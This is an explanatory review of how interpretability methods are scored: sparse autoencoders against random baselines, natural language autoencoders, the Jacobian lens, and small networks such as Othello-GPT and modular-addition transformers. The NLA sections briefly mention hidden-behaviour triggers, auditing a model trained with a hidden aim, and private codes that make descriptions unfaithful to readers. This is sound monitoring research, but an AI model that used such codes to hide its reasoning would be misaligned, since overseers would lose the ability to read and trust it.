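The directions have changed, but the same few components are active. An SAE could recover them from $Wx$ much as it could from $x$, even though $W$ is untrained. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and in small experiments random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

Another measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each SAE latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$, counted over the passages that activate it most. The entropy

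$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is zero if the SAE latent fires on only one token, and 3 bits if it divides its activity equally among eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low. Their SAE latents mostly responded to one word or a few, which is easy to describe and therefore scores well.

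So a good auto-interpretability score can come from patterns in human-written text, even if the network has learned nothing from that text. Finding thousands of SAE latents with clear English descriptions is therefore only weak evidence, on its own, that a model shares human concepts. But the experiment does not show that the descriptions were wrong. Heap and colleagues note that a random network does perform a basic kind of computation, which the SAE may describe faithfully. They also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. The experiment also does not show directly that the score penalises alien representations, because a random network has no learned features to miss.

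### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one SAE design on three tests from the previous section.

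| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one SAE latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | directions, approximately | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that some entries in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match almost any labelled concept by chance. They describe their result as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs".

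The two numbers make the auto-interpretability result look stronger than it is. The score depends on when an SAE latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder, only about 30% of SAE latents scored above 0.7, which is still a lot for random weights but far from parity.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of them starting close enough to reach an arbitrary feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ and still take the form

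$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where training is free to choose $u$, a direction at right angles to $r$. If $u$ lines up with a feature, $v$ has a similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about where the features are, even if it can't point straight at them.

No single random version matched the trained SAE on every test. In comparisons across several models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 cases on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so the tests do measure some of what an SAE learns. But the margin over a partly random dictionary is small, which makes a respectable score hard to interpret without such a comparison.

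### Scoring without written explanations

Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, propose dropping the written description. They call an SAE latent interpretable if a person can distinguish examples that activate it from examples that do not, even without being able to explain how.

In their main test, the judge sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder. Four passages activate a given SAE latent and have the relevant tokens highlighted. The intruder activates other SAE latents but not this one, and has random tokens highlighted. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 SAE latents from a small language model and averaged 64%. They scored above 80% on a third of the SAE latents and below 30% on only one in seven. They also gave the task to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose scores had a rank correlation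 of 0.83 with theirs.

This widens what can count as interpretable, because a feature that people could learn from examples but could not name would pass. The image unit from Network Dissection that responded to both jets and white ellipsoids would have a good chance of passing, since people can see what the pictures have in common even though English has no word for it.

But the judge still has to see the resemblance. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept language models as judges only to the extent that they agree with people. They found that people usually scored higher than Claude, and they welcomed this as a sign that the language model was not picking up convoluted patterns that people would miss. That makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can understand. But if the aim is to find out what the network represents, the test could miss SAE latents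 that track convoluted patterns, because it would count them as uninterpretable.

Their second method replaces the large language model with a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages get similar vectors. Take a new firing passage $q^+$, $N$ other firing passages $e_i^+$ and $N$ non-firing passages $e_i^-$. The method computes

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right)$$

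and does the equivalent for a new non-firing passage. High values mean that the passages that activate the SAE latent form a cluster. No person or chatbot looks at them, so the test might seem free of human concepts. However, ordinary embedding models did the task badly, and Paulo and Belrose had to train one for it. They used about 300 SAE latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection (in which the judge predicts whether a passage contains any firing token). The embedding model therefore learned what counts as similar from SAE latents that already had good English descriptions.

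### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA rewrites an activation as a few paragraphs of English, where an SAE would use dictionary directions, and then tries to recover the activation from the text alone.

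It has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text $z$. The reconstructor reads $z$, without access to $h$, and outputs a vector $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Training tries to make that vector match the original, minimising the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2 .$$

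The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several texts for one activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2} ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An NLA that ignored its input and always output the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

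The formula contains no labels and no judge of whether the text makes sense. Nothing in the objective requires the text to be meaningful English, so the FVE may not measure how much of an activation English can express. In early runs that began from unmodified copies of the model, some verbalisers came to write garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a "warm start". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text, asked it to describe what a language model reading each one must be "thinking about", and trained both parts on the answers. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

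The English therefore comes from the warm start and the penalty, which also bring in a human-style idea of what a model's thoughts are like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they did not study closely.

The descriptions do contain information. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs to steer the model. About half the time, the new line ended with the mouse rhyme. Auditors have also used NLAs to investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a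 hidden aim.

### What the unexplained variance measures

If an NLA explains 70% of the variance, some of the other 30% might be information that English can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may hold information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it. But reconstruction could fall short for several other reasons.

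The gap may have several causes besides the limits of English. The verbaliser has fewer than 500 tokens, so it has to leave things out even if it could express each of them. Training was also unfinished, since FVE was still rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, an NLA trained on 100,000 documents reached 0.75, while one trained on 20,000 reached 0.70. More documents do not make English more expressive, so at least that part of the gap has another cause. The reconstructor may also produce the wrong activation from a good description. And the verbaliser picks its words partly at random, so the same activation can get a better or worse text each time.

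FVE also weights every direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not the network uses that direction. The unexplained 30% could be mostly noise, or it could include a small component that determines what the model does next.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, usefully distinguish three reasons why information may be missing from a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description of an activation. The information may not be in the activation, the training objective may not reward including it, or the NLA may not have learned to include it yet. They tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on facts that people had labelled, such as an essay author's native language and the period in which a book was written. For nearly every wording of the question, the model identified these facts more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from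 the original text. So the descriptions can reveal information that the model has but does not normally output.

Yet on two tests, one of them about the historical period, performance improved early in training and then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA had replaced useful information with details that helped reconstruction more. If they are right, the information was lost because it didn't help reconstruction enough, even though the NLA had earlier expressed it in English.

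The explained part is no better as a measure of what can be said in English. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of 500 tokens can carry about $500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300$ bits. In principle, the verbaliser and reconstructor could use those bits as a private code in which words lack their normal meanings. FVE could then be high for an activation that no English description could capture using words in their normal sense.

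Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes, but in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on wording that was false. When Dingeto swapped in an independently trained reconstructor, most of that dependence disappeared while the dependence on true statements survived, so the describer and the original reconstructor had evidently developed their own convention.

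### Accurate reconstruction from false descriptions

On a real model, Dingeto found that the score depended mostly on the gist of a description. Dingeto took an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and checked whether reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the test detected dependence on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. That is a lower bound, because the method often misses real dependence. When checked on a topic that the activation was known to encode, it detected the dependence only 28% of the time. Still, the high score is not good evidence for each sentence in a description.

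Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation. A text can do that while describing the activation wrongly. Directions to "the house with the green door" can get a visitor to the right house even if the door is blue, as long as no other door in the street is painted. In Slava Chalnev's independently developed version of the method, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the text-based decoder did.

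Zhang and Turner tested how far descriptions can depart from the truth and still allow identification. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the descriptions used in the warm start. In one run, they told Claude to write false descriptions related to the text. For example, the description for a snippet about a workshop on Latin American textiles placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages. Another language model then judged how many of the finished NLA's claims were "plausible", meaning true of the text.

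| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false descriptions reconstructed almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction barely corrected this NLA and made the normal one less truthful than it was at the start. Training did remove useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, the NLA stopped producing it within 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space and carries no information.

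One of two proposed explanations for the success of the false descriptions is that a few true fragments account for most of it. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when it made up everything else, and the final paragraph of the description, which is about that word, matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only those final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

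The other explanation is that the falsehoods are systematic. If Claude's false descriptions of recipes tended to mention ships, the reconstructor could learn that "ships" means a recipe. Dingeto's artificial examples show that such codes can develop. The final-paragraph result supports the first explanation, but both may contribute.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, fairly old model, and the training set was also small, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. Of its claims about a text's theme, 64% were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. But its FVE was only 0.61, lower than the NLA trained on falsehoods achieved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA output for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

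The reconstruction score needs no list of human concepts, but it does not measure whether the description is true. To check that, researchers have so far relied on facts that people can verify. Bazzani and Mossing used labelled attributes, and they also improved their NLA's accuracy by having a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. With prolonged use of this reward, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. A claim about an unfamiliar feature would be hard to verify, so it could earn little credit even if it were true.

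### How much a model is ready to say

An NLA trains another network to put activations into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked instead which parts of an activation the model itself is in a position to report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model goes on to produce. For layer $\ell$, they compute

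$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] ,$$

the average effect of a change at position $t$ on the final layer at that position and later ones. They average over many positions in a thousand prompts, so that what remains is the model's general tendency to say something and not the effect of one context. Multiplying by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point.

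Usually only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations built from a small number of them, typically up to 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. When they extracted the model's representation of particular concepts, the J-space part made up a median of 6 to 7%.

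That small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model thought of an item in a category, such as sports, and then named it. Replacing the J-space part of the item's concept with another item's moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the much larger remainder.

The model can also use information without having it ready to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". When asked, the model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also had it continue text whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, which requires keeping track of length,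 but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was.

Much of the 90% of a model's activity outside the J-space may still be expressible in English. The same concept can have one part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it, as the sports did. The lens also detects only concepts that match a single token, so it misses many that take a phrase to express. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, says that the lens only imperfectly approximates whatever space the model reasons in, and that the model does not always use such a space. On other models and with a different measure, NLAs can explain well over 10% of the variance, partly because a reconstructor can infer a great deal from a few words.

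People can also describe quantities that a model uses but isn't ready to say. Line length was missing from the lens, but "the number of characters in the line" describes it well. Gurnee and colleagues could look for it because people already have that concept. If the model used another quantity just as automatically, and nobody had thought of that quantity, it could be missing from both the lens and the researchers' list of things to check.

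## Small networks whose internal variables surprised researchers

Researchers have worked out which quantities a few small networks track, and none was the obvious label to try. The networks do simple jobs, such as predicting legal moves in a board game or adding two numbers, so researchers know exactly what information each job requires. They can therefore work out what a labelled test would have concluded about each network before anyone knew which quantities it tracked.

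### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

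Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network kept track of the board. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. The researchers then edited the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc differently. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position when checked against that board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded that the network represented the board, and that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

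A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time with these labels, compared with 75.0% for black and white. Steering with the "mine" or "yours" direction flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as few as with more complicated nonlinear edits. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attended only to one player's moves.

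In hindsight this coding makes sense. Once the discs are "mine" and "yours", the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network has to learn it only once. Li and colleagues were right that the network represented the board, but they misjudged the form it took because they had labelled the discs black and white. Nanda and colleagues saw this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the natural categories to a person looking at the board.

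### What a colour test would score

Suppose an SAE recovers the network's variables perfectly. One latent fires when a given disc is "mine", and another fires when black is to move. A tester who thinks in colours asks whether the disc is black.

| Disc belongs to | Player to move | Disc's colour | "Mine" SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | Black | Fires |
| Player to move | White | White | Silent on colour, but fires |
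| Opponent | Black | White | Does not fire |
| Opponent | White | Black | Does not fire |

If the four cases are equally common, the "mine" latent fires on as many white discs as black ones, so it predicts "black" with 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

A linear probe that uses both variables does better but can't get every case right. Let $m = 1$ if the disc is "mine" and $b = 1$ if black is to move, with 0 otherwise. The probe answers "black" when $w_1 m + w_2 b + c$ is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

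$$w_1 + w_2 + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad c > 0 ,$$

which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. To get both white cases right, it needs

$$w_1 + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 + c < 0 ,$$

which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$. Both sums can't hold, so the probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. A dictionary with one entry for black discs and one for white would score 100%, although the network uses neither variable. The test would put the wrong dictionary first.

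The 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured includes empty squares, so it is not the same as this 75% ceiling. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about $0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.5 = 0.765$. The linear colour probes therefore seem to have learned almost nothing about colour. Ordinary training would be expected to produce this result, because it penalises confident mistakes. When the four cases are equally common, the best linear fit gives every disc a 50% chance of being black.

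Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) later used Othello and chess to evaluate SAEs in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, and avoided this mistake. Their formal list of Othello properties mentions black and white discs, but Karvonen's post *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* explains that they labelled squares as mine, yours or empty. The paper also describes taking activations only immediately before white's moves, when every black disc is "yours" and the two codings agree. They knew to do this because Nanda and colleagues had already studied the network, but someone testing an SAE on an unfamiliar network would have no earlier study to guide them.

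Even with the right labels, it was unclear how to score an SAE. One of the benchmark's measures, coverage, takes the F1 score of the SAE latent that best matches each square's state and averages these scores. The best Othello SAE scored 0.52, compared with 0.99 for linear probes. The other measure, board reconstruction, also gives credit to a latent that reliably implies a square's state but fires on only some of the boards where the square is in that state. The best score on this measure was 0.95. A latent for a familiar cluster of discs would score badly on coverage but well on reconstruction. Karvonen acknowledges in a post that an SAE could represent the network faithfully and still have a coverage score well below 1.

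### What later Othello studies changed

Later studies have supported the "mine" and "yours" coding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports it even in a network with one layer. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) covers versions of the game with changed rules, including one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and the same kind of linear probe still worked. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that several larger language models trained on the game also learned the board's layout.

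It is less clear that the network tracks the whole board as a person would. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes read a square less accurately when its contents made no difference to the next legal moves. The network still represents such squares to some extent. They may matter later in the game, and the same weights also process positions where they matter immediately. Rofin and colleagues used the lower accuracy to explain earlier evidence that the network's representation of the board is fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same moves. A person would easily tell these boards apart, but a network that only has to predict legal moves has less need to distinguish them. Nanda and colleagues had also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves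 before it had computed the full board.

Training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes evidence that a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. The paper's own experiments used the network trained on random games. They scored each move by comparing how far the network's activation moved from one turn to the next with the usual distance in legal games. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method needs no labels for the board, but it needs a collection of games known to be legal.

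Even the "mine" directions may be only part of the answer. Ordinary probes use 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead gave each square a vector $r_s$ and each state (mine, yours or empty) a vector $f_c$. Their probe turns the activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

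$$r_s^\top B f_c .$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes, and the 192 directions could be recovered from it almost exactly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions may be projections of a richer, compositional code. Edits based on either kind of probe changed the predicted moves with almost no mistakes, so those experiments don't show which description is closer to what the network does. If Lee and colleagues are right, a test that expects a separate SAE latent for each square and state uses the right concepts but is wrong about how the network combines them.

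### Adding numbers by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, usually 113. This is modular addition, which people do with 12 when they work out that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, with no digits and no indication of which numbers are larger.

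Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. The sum $9 + 5$ on a 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each unit is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are $(0, -1)$ for 9 and $(-0.87, 0.50)$ for 5. Standard trigonometric identities then give the coordinates of the combined angle:

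$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0 + 0.50 = 0.50$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87$$

These are the coordinates of 60°, the position of 2. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by how close its position is to that angle, using $\cos(60^\circ - 30^\circ c)$. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, and the answers 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

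That is a narrow lead, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be much narrower. The network therefore uses several circles, on which the numbers advance by different angles. If a second circle advances by 150° per unit, the answer 2 gets a total score of 2 across both circles, and the next-highest total is 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues' networks use three to eight of these circles, or frequencies. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the weights and activations and removing individual frequencies.

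Someone listing labels for this task would probably start from school arithmetic, such as the last digit, whether a number is even, or whether the sum passes 113. The network needs no variable for passing 113, because moving around a circle already wraps the sum. The variables it does use would look unfamiliar. If one of them goes round its circle 14 times between 0 and 113, its cosine peaks every 8.07 numbers, so the peaks fall near 8, 16 and 24 at first but near 97 and 105 by the end. An SAE latent that tracked this wave perfectly would look like a faulty detector of multiples of eight.

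Networks that place numbers on circles can still use different algorithms to add them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the rotation method the "clock" and shows that different training settings can produce another method, the "pizza", which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60° again. If two numbers are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network has to rely on other circles for that pair. A probe for a number's position on a circle would succeed on both kinds of network, so researchers have to examine what a network does with the positions to tell which method it uses.

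*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* later proposed that these solutions share a single abstract algorithm, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gave a theory of why training reliably produces these frequencies in two-layer networks. Researchers still dispute how networks carry out the wider family of group operations studied in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

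### A fractal predicted from the data

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) first calculated what a network should represent, given the statistics of its training data, and then looked for it.

Their data came from hidden Markov processes, which are random sources with a hidden state that affects both the next token and the next state. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state. The best they can do is keep a probability for each possible state, called a belief state, and update it after every token. If $\eta$ is the current list of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, Bayes' rule gives

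$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where the bottom line just makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. The process then has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees "a" should believe there is a 73% chance that the process is now in A, and a 13.5% chance each for B and C. If the next token is "b", the probabilities become about 37% for A, 52% for B and 11% for C.

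Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each new token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next token shrinks that copy again. For many processes, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal for a three-state process called Mess3 and trained a transformer on its tokens. They then looked for a two-dimensional projection of the final activations that matched the calculated belief states. The result closely resembled the fractal, and networks that were better at predicting tokens represented it more accurately.

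Cao and colleagues describe a follow-up study of how the network computes these activations. Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, but the network's attention layers add up small corrections from all the earlier tokens. So the original theory correctly predicted where the activations would lie, but one could not infer the network's procedure from Bayes' rule.

This experiment also used labels, since the researchers fitted their two-dimensional view to belief states they had calculated. They derived those labels from the mathematics of the data rather than from a list of familiar concepts. But calculating them requires complete knowledge of the process that produced the data, which nobody has for ordinary text.

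The hidden state itself would have been a more obvious label, but a misleading one. After "ab" in the example above, an ideal observer can name the current state correctly only 52% of the time. A test that used the state as the right answer would therefore count the other 48% as errors, even for a method that recovered the network's belief perfectly.

### Which networks get explained

None of these representations is alien, since "mine", an angle on a circle and a probability are all familiar concepts that people could state once they had found them. These cases are good evidence that the bias can exist and that, as with the capital and lowercase L features, it can arise even when nothing is hard to understand. They are also mildly encouraging about avoiding the bias, because researchers corrected their mistake without needing new concepts. In Othello, researchers also had a clue, since nonlinear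 probes could recover colours that linear probes could not, but they could notice this only because they had a complete record of every board.

These successes are weak evidence of how often people can state what a network represents. Researchers tend to publish when they have explained a network, and would probably not publish one that nobody could explain. They also chose tasks with mathematics that people already understood, and networks trained on such tasks may be unusually likely to have variables that people can recognise.

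Even Othello-GPT is only partly explained. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with short rules about which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty, which move came last and which discs had just flipped. In the layer where the rules fit best, they predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well. When the researchers switched off the neurons that seemed to recognise a particular legal move, that move usually became less likely but seldom disappeared from the network's predictions, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Some of the remaining neurons may follow rules too long for the method to express. Others may take part in computations spread over many neurons, and nobody yet knows whether those computations can be described as simply as "mine" and "yours".

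## Composed, curved and distributed representations

The colour test failed on Othello-GPT because it used the wrong labels. A test with the right labels can also fail if it is designed to find a separate direction for each concept but the network stores the concept in some other form.

### Colours and shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways neurons could represent coloured shapes. With ten colours and ten shapes, a compositional code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, 20 in total, and a red square activates two of them. Another code has one unit for each pair, such as "red square", so it needs 100 units and activates one at a time. A probe for "red" would work on either code. On the 100-unit code it would add up the ten units for red shapes, although Olah argues that such a network has no red feature.

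Now suppose a network uses the 20-unit code and researchers train an SAE on its activations. Let $c$ be the direction for red and $s$ the direction for square, each of length one and at right angles to the other. The activation for a red square is $x = c + s$, and an SAE could reproduce it exactly in either of two ways:

$$x = 1 \cdot c + 1 \cdot s \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

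For a red square, the SAE's activity adds up to 2 if the dictionary has separate entries for red and square, but only about 1.41 if it has a single entry for red squares, whose direction must also have length one. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the 100-entry dictionary, as is any penalty that counts active SAE latents, because a red square activates one latent instead of two. A simple encoder can also detect the pair by doubling the overlap between $x$ and the red-square direction and then subtracting $\sqrt{2}$, which gives $\sqrt{2}$ for a red square and zero for a red circle. We would therefore expect an SAE with a large enough dictionary to return 100 pairs from a network that has 20 parts. Feature absorption comes from the same pressure to use fewer entries.

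Which dictionary scores best then depends on the choice of labels. The table gives the F1 score of the best single SAE latent when all 100 combinations are equally common.

| Dictionary | Label "red" | Label "red square" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 entries (colours and shapes) | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 100 entries (pairs) | 0.18 | 1.00 |

These scores depend only on when each SAE latent fires, so they would be the same whether the network stored parts or pairs. The number of latents the test allows also matters. With two latents, the 20-entry dictionary can identify red squares perfectly, by requiring both "red" and "square" to fire. The 100-entry dictionary needs ten latents to identify everything red, and with five its F1 score would be only 0.67.

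One difference between the codes is what the next layer can compute from them. Olah points out that if each colour-shape pair has its own unit, a later neuron could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No linear function can do this with separate units for colours and shapes, for the same reason that no linear probe could read a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" and which player is to move.

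Olah's main point is that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A set of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the network needs $2^n$ patterns to tell the combinations apart, so it can store at most $m$ such features. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can store $2^m$ items. Seven neurons could store all 100 coloured shapes, but a later neuron could no longer pick out most colours or shapes with a linear function. The two strategies can mix when only a few features are active at once, because the combinations that never occur leave room for other features.

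Olah considers composition good news for interpretability because people could understand 100 objects by learning 20 parts, but this only helps if the method returns the parts.

### A model that draws giraffes

Suppose a model draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into fifty measurements, such as size, furriness and tail length. Its later layers draw whatever body those measurements describe and never use a variable for "giraffe".

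An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find a giraffe latent anyway, because giraffes are a recurring combination of measurements and SAE training penalizes one active entry less than fifty. A larger dictionary might add a latent for "fat giraffe". The giraffe latent would do well on label-based tests, since it would fire on exactly the right requests and a judge given the description "giraffe" would predict it perfectly. Yet if researchers set the fifty measurements to those of a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A dictionary of animals would not reveal that ability. The human concept here comes from the requests, but both the method and the test would lead researchers to mistake it for one of the network's own variables.

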